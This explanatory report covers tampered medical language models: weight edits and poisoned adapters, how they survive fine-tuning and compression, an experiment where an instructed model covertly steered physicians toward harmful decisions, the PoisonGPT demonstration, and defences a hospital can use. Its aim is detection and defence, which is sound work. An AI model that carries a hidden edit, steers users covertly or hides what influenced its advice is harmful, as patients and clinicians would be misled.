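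The researchers also tried to weaken the attack by shrinking the adapter's weights. This lowered the attack success rate for unnecessary X-rays from 100% to 72%, but lowered it less for other tasks.

Even the X-ray result, a drop from 100% to 72% after rescaling, is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but 100% is also the share of patients for whom the poisoned model recommended an X-ray. If 72% is that share after rescaling, the whole effect was removed, because the original model recommended an X-ray to 74% of patients. If 72% is a true success rate, most of the effect remained.

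Another doubt is that the printed formula may contain a misprint. It replaces each weight x with x(1 − αe⁻ˣ), where α is at most 0.008 for A and 0.016 for B. The article describes this as shrinking large values more than small ones, but the formula shrinks large positive weights less. It shrinks all weights close to zero by nearly the same small fraction, because e⁻ˣ is then close to 1. At the strongest setting, the product BA would lose only about 2.4% of its size, which is unlikely to have lowered the X-ray figure by 28 points.

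*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether Astra could also identify malicious adapters by reading them. Given a base model and two adapters as plain text, and unable to run code, Astra chose the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would get 16 right on average, and would do this well only about once in a hundred tries. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, got 14. However, no model found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour. When the researchers asked about one fully poisoned model, Astra mostly answered that training had taught the model to stop writing early. Astra's correct choices between adapters may therefore rest on superficial differences that another attack would not produce.

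### Whether later training removes an edit

Hospitals often fine-tune a model before using it, which may weaken an edit that no one has noticed. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and further training. They trained the edited models on commonsense questions or a general question-answering set, both unrelated to the edits.

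The table gives the share of 100 edited facts from zsRE that still worked after training on the commonsense questions.

| Editing method and model | Before training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| MEMIT, Llama-2 7B | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |
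| AlphaEdit, Llama-2 7B | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits, but a hospital could not rely on this. Full fine-tuning removed about three quarters of the edits in Llama-2 and almost none in GPT-J. In every reported case, more than half of the edits survived LoRA, the cheaper method that a hospital department is more likely to use.

AlphaEdit edits, which are the hardest to trace, were more fragile than MEMIT edits in most of these comparisons. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit stores its changes in directions that the model hardly uses for its existing knowledge, so later training can overwrite them freely. They did not test ROME, the method most often used to plant single falsehoods, so it is uncertain whether its edits survive later training. Han and colleagues' claim that edits carry over to fine-tuned models is plausible for some models but not established.

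Fine-tuning sometimes increased the success rate of edits. After 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT2-XL, full fine-tuning raised the rate from 77.9% to 81.2%, because some edits that had failed began to work. A test before local training could therefore miss a false answer that appears only afterwards, which is a reason to test the finished model.

Cheng and colleagues also tried training only some of the layers. Training just the edited layers removed edits effectively but modestly reduced performance on the new task. Surprisingly, training only the layers that had not been edited also removed more edits than training the whole model.

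A model that stops giving a planted answer may not return to the true one, and it may still retain the planted fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* taught models a series of facts and found that an early fact could still be detected in the output probabilities after twenty more had been taught, even when the model answered the question about it wrongly.

Compression also weakens edits, but probably not enough to remove them at the levels people commonly use. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) made batches of 50 edits with MEMIT, LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning, then compressed the models. The edits became less reliable as compression increased, and when the weights were rounded, reliability fell most between 4 and 2 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy of an altered model could therefore still give the planted answer. Edits generally worked better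 when made after compression than before it, so a compressed copy from an unknown publisher may contain an edit that was added after compression and not weakened by it.

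## Experiments on whether physicians notice a model that steers them

If nobody at a hospital detects an altered model by testing it or inspecting its weights, the physicians who read its answers are the last people who could notice the change. No published experiment appears to have given physicians a model with altered weights. Researchers have instead produced bad advice with methods such as hidden instructions or prepared wrong suggestions. In the most direct of these experiments, the model led most of the physicians into at least one harmful decision, and only two physicians suspected that it was steering them.

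### One model, two sets of instructions

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, recruited 225 physicians with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injury or disease. The physicians came from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. They made a sequence of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised neurocritical care cases with the help of an AI model.

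Each physician used the same model under two conditions. The researchers instructed it to steer the physician towards correct options in the "aligned" condition and towards harmful ones in the "adversarial" condition. Experts decided by consensus which options were correct and which were harmful, so "harmful" refers to their judgment, not to actual harm to a patient.

The physicians were blind to the instructions, which matters because someone who expects sabotage will look for it. The same physicians made decisions in both conditions, so differences in skill between them cannot explain the result. The experiment was also randomised. In this kind of design, researchers usually randomise the order of the conditions or the cases assigned to each, so that harder cases or tired physicians don't end up mostly in one condition.

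| | Aligned model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | about 15% | about 26% |

The percentages come from 2,485 decisions for which the model had a target. After statistical adjustment, the rate of harmful decisions was 47 percentage points higher with the adversarial model (95% confidence interval 43 to 51).

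The number of physicians who made at least one harmful choice, 190, depends partly on how many decisions each one faced. Physicians averaged about 11 targeted decisions each, or five to six in each condition if they divided evenly. If every adversarial decision had carried an independent 49% risk of a harmful choice, about 97% of the physicians would have made at least one. The actual share was 84%, so the harmful choices were somewhat concentrated among certain physicians, and 35 made none. Those 35 may have been better at resisting. But the decisions came in sequence, so a physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis may also have found the harmful treatment that followed from it more reasonable.

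Both models in the comparison steered, so it does not show what the physicians would have decided alone. Some of the 58-point gap in correct decisions may be due to help from the aligned model.

### What the physicians noticed

Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 (74%) reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 reported something unusual, but it is hard to judge how much their reports mean without knowing how many physicians also found the aligned model unusual.

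Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. Such suspicion matters to a hospital because it gives a physician a reason to warn colleagues and have someone check the weights, whereas a physician who just thinks the model is unreliable may only ignore its next answer. The reports are consistent with Youssef and colleagues' expectation that users would blame an edited model's bad answers on ordinary unreliability.

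Barrit and colleagues found that clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians against a model that steered them. They conclude that physicians' expertise and authority over decisions are not enough to make conversational AI safe in the clinic.

The paper is a preprint, posted on 7 October 2026. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, notes that it has not been peer reviewed and that the physicians were given written cases. Yesil (2026), in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, describes the cases as simulated and notes that the experiment does not show that everyday tools are malicious. On a real ward, a nurse or pharmacist might object to a harmful order, and the physician would be responsible for a living patient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output,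 seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. The rate of harmful decisions in practice could therefore be quite different from 49%.

### Wrong advice from less persuasive systems

Other experiments have found that wrong advice misleads clinicians, even when the system cannot give reasons for it. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

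| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, although they resisted it more often than the others did.

A more recent study, published in the journal NEJM AI, used a language model and found a smaller effect. Doctors' diagnostic accuracy fell from 84.9% to 73.3% when they received deliberately wrong suggestions, according to LaPresse's *AI in medicina* (2026), an Italian news report. The report gives the fall as 14 points rather than 11.6, which may be an adjusted estimate.

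In the NEJM AI study, doctors with more than ten years of practice were more vulnerable than younger colleagues, but in the mammogram study experience helped. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, also describes experienced primary care physicians as much more resilient to AI mistakes. The results may differ because experience helps most when physicians can check the advice directly, as a radiologist can by looking at the mammogram again. Given the conflicting results, a hospital should not count on its senior doctors to catch a manipulated model.

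Wrong advice can also make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study in which health professionals became significantly less accurate than their own baseline when the AI was wrong. Barrit and colleagues' two conditions do not allow this comparison.

One trial in real clinics had more reassuring results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two groups apart, which suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the model's assessments. But nobody had made the chatbot give wrong advice, so the trial doesn't show whether these physicians would have resisted such advice. An altered recommendation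 for one drug would also leave most notes unchanged, so this kind of comparison could miss its effect.

### Explanations and citations

There is only weak evidence that asking a model to justify its advice helps physicians spot errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that correct suggestions from a language model helped less experienced physicians, but biased ones greatly reduced the benefit, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

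Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined citations in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. For the test with physicians, CORA ran on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could change their own. Nobody tampered with CORA, so its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes.

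Overall, CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The physician kept the right answer in only 31 of those cases (64.6%).

Physicians kept their own correct answer much more often when they thought that none of the cited sources supported CORA's wrong one. They kept it in 23 of 25 such cases, compared with 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the appearance of support at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more willing to see support in a source.

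Citations would help physicians catch a planted falsehood, because editing a model's weights doesn't change the guideline it cites. They would help little if the edit only changed which treatment the model prefers, because a real guideline would support the recommendation.

### Warnings and first judgements

Telling clinicians that advice comes from an AI probably does little to protect them from wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. Training may not help much either. Francesco Branda, who co-wrote a letter to NEJM AI about the study of wrong suggestions, told LaPresse that AI-specific training does not protect doctors and sometimes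 makes them less vigilant. He and his co-author recommend independent audits and mandatory review of high-risk decisions instead.

Having physicians decide before they see the model's answer looks more promising. Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first were noticeably more likely to defer to it. Physicians who decide first can still benefit from good advice. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians diagnosed better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs.

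Having physicians record their own answers before they see the model's is only a partial safeguard, however. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all did this, and they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. The recorded answers may be more useful to a hospital as a way to detect altered weights. If physicians kept changing their prescriptions to the same drug after consulting the model, the hospital would have a reason to investigate.

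### What should carry over to an edited model

If altered weights led a model to write the same messages as Barrit and colleagues' adversarial model, physicians should respond in the same way and become suspicious just as rarely. They react to the text on the screen, which doesn't show whether it came from a hidden instruction or from changed weights.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to a model with one edited fact. The instruction gave the adversarial model a goal to pursue throughout a conversation, by choosing arguments that suited the case and responding to what the physician wrote. A rank-one edit gives a model no such goal. If a physician questioned the planted claim, the model might not defend it, since edited models sometimes contradicted an inserted fact and often failed to apply it to new patient cases.

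Fine-tuning could come closer to the adversarial model's behaviour. The models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned gave plausible reasons for their biased recommendations, so an attacker might be able to fine-tune a model on conversations in which an assistant steers a doctor. None of the experiments described here tested whether such training would work or whether physicians would notice.

In one respect, an edited model may be harder to catch than the adversarial one. Barrit and colleagues' model gave each physician misleading advice on several decisions, so each had several chances to become suspicious. A model with one altered association would give sound advice on almost everything else, and physicians might come to trust it. The mammogram study is closer to this case because its suggestions were fixed and mostly correct. Radiologists of every experience level still followed many of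 the wrong ones.

All these experiments used wrong or harmful advice, so a sufficiently careful physician had an error to find. There would be no such error if the model's preference among treatments had merely shifted. The drug-advertisement study described earlier measured such shifts in models, not in physicians, and according to Inc. Russia, the researchers cautioned that the study does not prove any effect on real prescriptions.

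Two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute in *PLOS Digital Health*, which Medical Insider reported in July 2026, suggest that physicians have difficulty detecting bad recommendations from how patients fare. In the experiments, 223 doctors imagined treating a rare disease with a new, unproven drug. An AI system labelled each fictional patient as more or less likely to respond, and after each decision the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following the labels even when the outcomes showed that they were wrong, and in one experiment the doctors failed to recognise that the drug did not work at all. If a model favoured one of two effective blood pressure drugs, the outcomes would differ far less, so physicians would be even less likely to notice the preference.

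## What is known from deployed systems, and what a hospital can check

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone altering the weights of a medical model in clinical use to favour a treatment. In the nearest precedents, a medical-records company took drug-company money to shape its prescribing alerts, and a security company put an edited model on a public hub as a demonstration.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has altered a deployed model. A case becomes public only if someone suspects the model and the hospital then finds the alteration and publishes what it found. In the experiment by Barrit and colleagues, only two of 225 physicians suspected manipulation. If ten hospitals were running altered models and each case independently had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 60% chance of no report.

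Privacy law may make tampering harder to detect. Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Veneno digital*, a newspaper article about their review of 41 studies, that exposing subtle sabotage would require combining data on thousands of patients from different hospitals, which laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict. Their article is about poisoned training data, but a shifted drug preference raises the same difficulty, because one hospital may see too few relevant patients to notice it.

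Another possible explanation is that attackers have had few targets so far. Few hospitals are known to run open-weight models for treatment questions, and Hokkaido's service began only in September 2026.

### Payments to shape clinical alerts

Practice Fusion, which made electronic health records software, agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid company in exchange for using its software to influence prescribing. Practice Fusion had asked for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

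There were over 230 million alerts from 2016 to 2019, according to court documents cited in MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme*. At that volume, the opioid company paid less than half a cent per alert.

The civil settlement also covered thirteen other arrangements, and the claims about them remain allegations. The government alleged that drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when a doctor would see it, and sometimes wrote its text. The alerts "did not always reflect accepted medical standards", which implies that some did.

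The case shows that a drug company has paid a vendor to change what its software recommends to doctors. It involved no language model and no change to weights. The Department of Justice mentions "numerous prescriptions" written after sponsored alerts but does not estimate how many of those prescriptions doctors would have written anyway.

The Practice Fusion case also suggests how a paid-for edit might be discovered. The settlement required the company to publish documents about its conduct, and *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont, links to an archive of more than 400 of them. Nobody can read an edit in a weight file the way they can read an alert, but paying for the edit would still leave invoices and emails. Investigators might find evidence of it in a company's records sooner than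 a hospital would find the edit in the model.

### An edited model on a public hub

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to plant one false fact in GPT-J, that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that developed GPT-J.

The page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not disclose the edit, according to the AI Incident Database. Hugging Face disabled the repository because the researchers' company, Mithril Security, had publicly admitted that the model was malicious. Nothing suggests that anyone had found the edit by examining the model.

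Huynh and Hardouin report that the accuracy of the edited and original models differed by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model recognises hateful statements. They conclude that evaluation can hardly detect such edits. ToxiGen is a poor test of that claim because it doesn't cover moon landings, the subject of the edit, but the medical studies also suggest that such edits are hard to detect. Mithril had a commercial interest in the problem because it was developing a product to certify where models come from.

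The demonstration shows that someone can publish an edited model under a misleading name on the hub that hospitals are likely to use. It doesn't show that any organisation adopted the model, or that a planted medical fact would have affected a patient.

### Which models the rules cover

In the United States, the first legal issue is whether the software counts as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that a 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition. Developers of excluded software do not have to meet FDA's device requirements before or after it goes on the market, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

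To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from diagnostic tests.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

A vision-language model intended to interpret X-rays fails the first condition, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out. A text model that gives doctors a list of treatment options can meet all four. The CITI Program, which provides research training, lists such software and drug-interaction alerts as examples that typically satisfy the third condition. The exclusion does not cover software for patients.

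FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The agency will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A local model that names one drug for hypertension might benefit from this change.

ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, reports in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026) that clinicians increasingly use general-purpose chatbots, which are not regulated as medical devices or validated for healthcare. A hospital that downloads a general-purpose open-weight model for its staff may have no device manufacturer to hold responsible.

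The fourth condition is poorly suited to language models. A doctor can read a model's stated reasons, but those reasons may omit what influenced the answer. In the drug-advertisement study by Omar and colleagues, the models acknowledged the advertisement's influence in only 30% of responses, according to HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026). A biased recommendation would also pass the doctor's review if a genuine guideline supported it.

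Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to software that counts as a device and can connect to a network. It took effect on 29 March 2023, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that a manufacturer applying to sell such a device must show "reasonable assurance" that the device and its related systems are secure. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives non-binding recommendations on how to document this. These duties apply to manufacturers of regulated devices, so a hospital that installs an unregulated model gets no such assurance.

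Under section 515C of the same Act, FDA can approve a plan for future changes to a device, such as retraining an AI model, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. A secret edit would violate any such plan, but no one could enforce the plan against the edit without first noticing it.

The European Union's AI Act addresses the threat more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against attacks on their training data or on pre-trained components used in training. The Act calls attacks on pre-trained components "model poisoning", and a manufacturer that unknowingly fine-tunes an edited base model would be a victim of one. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August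 2028 for AI in products that already need independent safety assessment, including many medical devices.

### One hospital adopts a modified model

Suppose a hospital wants its doctors to use a model published by a small company for questions about drugs, and the company describes it as a well-known open-weight model fine-tuned on clinical text. None of the checks below would be enough alone, and no published study appears to have tested them together in a hospital.

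#### Establish where the model came from

The hospital should first ask why it needs this version. If the original developer's model does the job nearly as well, choosing it removes one opportunity for tampering.

If the hospital still wants the company's version, it should ask for the exact base model, the training examples, the settings and any adapter as a separate file. It should download the base model itself from the developer's official page. Huynh and Hardouin note that Hugging Face lets only an organisation's administrators upload to its page, so this avoids models uploaded by impostors with similar names.

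It does not detect a dishonest publisher or a dishonest employee of the real developer. A vendor's documents are not proof either. The US government alleged that Practice Fusion obtained official certification by concealing that its software did not meet all the requirements.

Even with complete training records, the hospital could not reproduce the file exactly. Huynh and Hardouin explain that randomness in hardware and software produces slightly different weights each time a model is trained. But if the hospital fine-tuned its own copy and compared it with the company's version, the comparison would still expose an edit made after training. It would not expose bias in the training examples.

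#### Verify the file

The hospital then checks the file's hash and, where the publisher provides one, its digital signature. It should repeat the hash check whenever the server loads the model. These checks catch a damaged download or a file that someone has since replaced, but not anything that was already wrong when the publisher signed the file.

It also misses changes to weights already loaded into the server's memory. The security firm Eclypsium has demonstrated such changes, and in one test the altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. A spokesperson for Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, said strong memory protections can block the attack. The hospital should therefore ask whoever runs its server whether these protections are switched on.

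Newer schemes restrict the weights to a particular computing environment. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes one such scheme, Weight Custody Manifest, from the company OPAQUE. The weights stay encrypted until the receiving server proves that it meets conditions signed by the model's builder, who can later withdraw access.

This might suit a vendor that delivers a private model to hospitals, but it is mainly meant to protect the vendor's property from the customer, and it cannot show that the weights were sound to begin with. It is still a developer preview. Its 91 public tests check the logic on synthetic evidence, not on real hardware, and a valid signature does not show whether an attacker has stolen the key from the chip.

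#### Compare the model with its base

The hospital next subtracts the base model's weights from the modified model's and checks whether the differences match the publisher's account. For example, if the publisher used a LoRA adapter with an inner dimension of 8, the difference for each matrix should have rank 8 at most, apart from rounding. A ninth component too large to be rounding error would need an explanation, even if it appeared in only one MLP matrix.

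Comparing the model's weights with those of its base version is the best check for a direct edit to one fact. It is little help in detecting biased fine-tuning, which can produce the same kind of differences as ordinary fine-tuning. It also requires the right base version and someone able to do the analysis, whom a small hospital might have to find at a university.

#### Test high-stakes drug choices

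Pharmacists and specialists should list the answers that, if wrong, would do the most harm or earn someone the most money. The list might include maximum doses, dangerous combinations, first-choice drugs for common conditions and expensive drugs with cheaper equivalents. The hospital then asks the modified model and the base model the same questions about these topics, using both short direct questions and patient cases, and doctors review the differences.

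A hospital needs to ask each question more than once because a model's answer can change between runs. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports that researchers led from Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested 20 open-weight models on unsafe clinical instructions and repeated each test ten times. The type of response varied within about a fifth of these groups of ten, and some groups included both safe and potentially harmful choices. If a model gives a dangerous answer on 20% of runs, one run has a 20% chance of revealing it and ten independent runs have an 89% chance.

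In the same study, brief safety reminders lowered the rate of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. Because different instructions could change the results, the hospital should test the model with the instructions its doctors will use.

These tests catch gross falsehoods about the drugs on the list and, if they include enough different patients, a large shift in which treatments the model prefers. They miss changes to what the model says about other drugs, small shifts in preference, and backdoors whose trigger never appears in the questions.

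A model can favour brands without having been tampered with. Researchers in Osaka analysed about 883,000 responses from five models with no known tampering. The models put a single commercial brand first in 97.5% of cases, chose the most expensive option in 74.5%, and matched doctors' prescriptions in only 29.7%, according to 24tv's *Будьте осторожны с советами чат-ботов*, a Ukrainian news report. If the base model has the same bias, the modified version's publisher probably didn't introduce it, but the hospital may still not want it.

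#### Restrict who can change the weights

Once the model passes, the hospital stores the approved file where the server can read it but not overwrite it. Replacing the file or loading an adapter should require two people and leave a record. These controls make it harder for one employee, or someone with one stolen password, to alter the model. They don't protect against an edit that was already in the downloaded file, and the two-person requirement fails if both people are dishonest.

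The same control should cover the model's instructions, the documents it searches and any examples for later fine-tuning, because someone who can change these may not need to edit the weights. Vega Barbas and colleagues report that 100 to 500 manipulated images could corrupt a system trained on millions, and that an attack's success depends on the number of bad examples, not their percentage. The percentage did matter in Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. These findings conflict, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a large dataset will dilute a few bad examples.

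#### Monitor recommendation rates

A hospital can record each drug the model recommends, the condition it is for and the version of the weights file in use, then track the monthly rates. If the model answers 300 hypertension questions a month and usually recommends one drug class in 35% of them, ordinary variation is about five percentage points either way, so a jump to 48% would stand out but a rise to 37% would not.

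Monitoring is most useful for detecting changes made after adoption, whether to the weights, the instructions or the documents. It misses a bias that was present from the first day unless the hospital has recommendation rates from the trusted base model to compare against. New guidelines, drug shortages and different patients can also change the rates, so staff should rerun a fixed set of cases before they suspect tampering.

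Hospitals that use the same model could compare their rates. Monthly totals for each drug contain no patient records, so sharing them should raise fewer privacy problems than sharing the data that Vega Barbas and colleagues have in mind. Very small totals might still identify someone, though. ECRI recommends that health systems set up AI governance committees and regularly audit their tools, which would make someone responsible for reviewing these figures.

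#### Keep a version to restore

The hospital should keep the last approved version of the model offline, including its adapter, instructions, settings and document collection. If the model's recommendations change suspiciously, staff can switch back within minutes and investigate afterwards. They should save the suspect version too, because overwriting it would destroy the evidence.

Restoring a saved version of the model does not detect alterations, and if the approved file was already altered, the hospital will restore the alteration too. The untouched base model is therefore worth keeping as a second fallback. Restoring the model also does not correct prescriptions that doctors have already written, so the hospital needs the monitoring records to find the affected patients.

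### Whether retrieval from guidelines corrects an edit

Many hospitals will want the model to search current guidelines before it answers. The search could correct a planted fact, but no published study appears to have tested this on a medical model with edited weights. The indirect evidence is mixed.

An edit stays active while the model reads the retrieved text. If someone has made a rank-one edit with "beta-blockers" as the subject and the retrieved guideline mentions beta-blockers, the edited matrix receives a key similar to the one the edit targeted and produces the planted value there too. The attention layers can also carry the guideline's wording into the answer. The theory does not predict which influence will be stronger.

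Some results suggest that the text a model is given often overrides what it learned in training. Researchers at Mount Sinai gave nine language models material that included real discharge summaries with one fake recommendation added. Several models treated the falsehoods as genuine medical guidance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI repeats lies*. If a false document can override training, a true one may be able to override an edit. Models also seem to reuse the text they are given. In the advertising study, when models chose the advertised drug, their justifications included 53% of the advertisement's claims, as HealthDay reports.

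Other results suggest that an edit can persist despite contrary text. For example, the medical vision-language models that Xu and colleagues edited with MEND usually still gave the planted answer when a question appealed to an official guideline or added other misleading material. Retrieving a full guideline passage might override an edit more often than a sentence in the question does.

Kimi K2.6's large improvement with retrieval at Hokkaido also does not show whether retrieved text can overcome a false association in a model's weights. The questions there were about the hospital's own documents, which the model had presumably never learned about, so it had no false associations about them.

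Han and colleagues warn that tampering may be harder to recognise in an agent, a system in which the model carries out several steps by itself, because users cannot easily trace information back to its source. The model may also choose the search terms and which results to use. If it searches only for evidence about one drug, the doctor may see an accurate passage that leaves out the alternatives.

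A hospital could test its own system on a copy that no doctor uses. Staff could ask for a drug's maximum dose, change the dose in the stored guideline to an obviously different number, and ask again. If the answer changes to match, the model is taking that dose from the document. If it doesn't, retrieval is not protecting that answer. The test covers only the facts that staff try, and a model that passes will also repeat any error that someone else puts in the documents. The drug companies in the Practice Fusion case allegedly helped choose the guidelines behind its alerts, so the people who select the documents should have no financial interest in them.

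If the system copies the guideline passage word for word from the stored document and shows it beside the model's answer, the doctor can catch a false dose even when retrieval has failed to correct it. This would not reveal whether an edit had changed which drug the model favors among those the guideline accepts.
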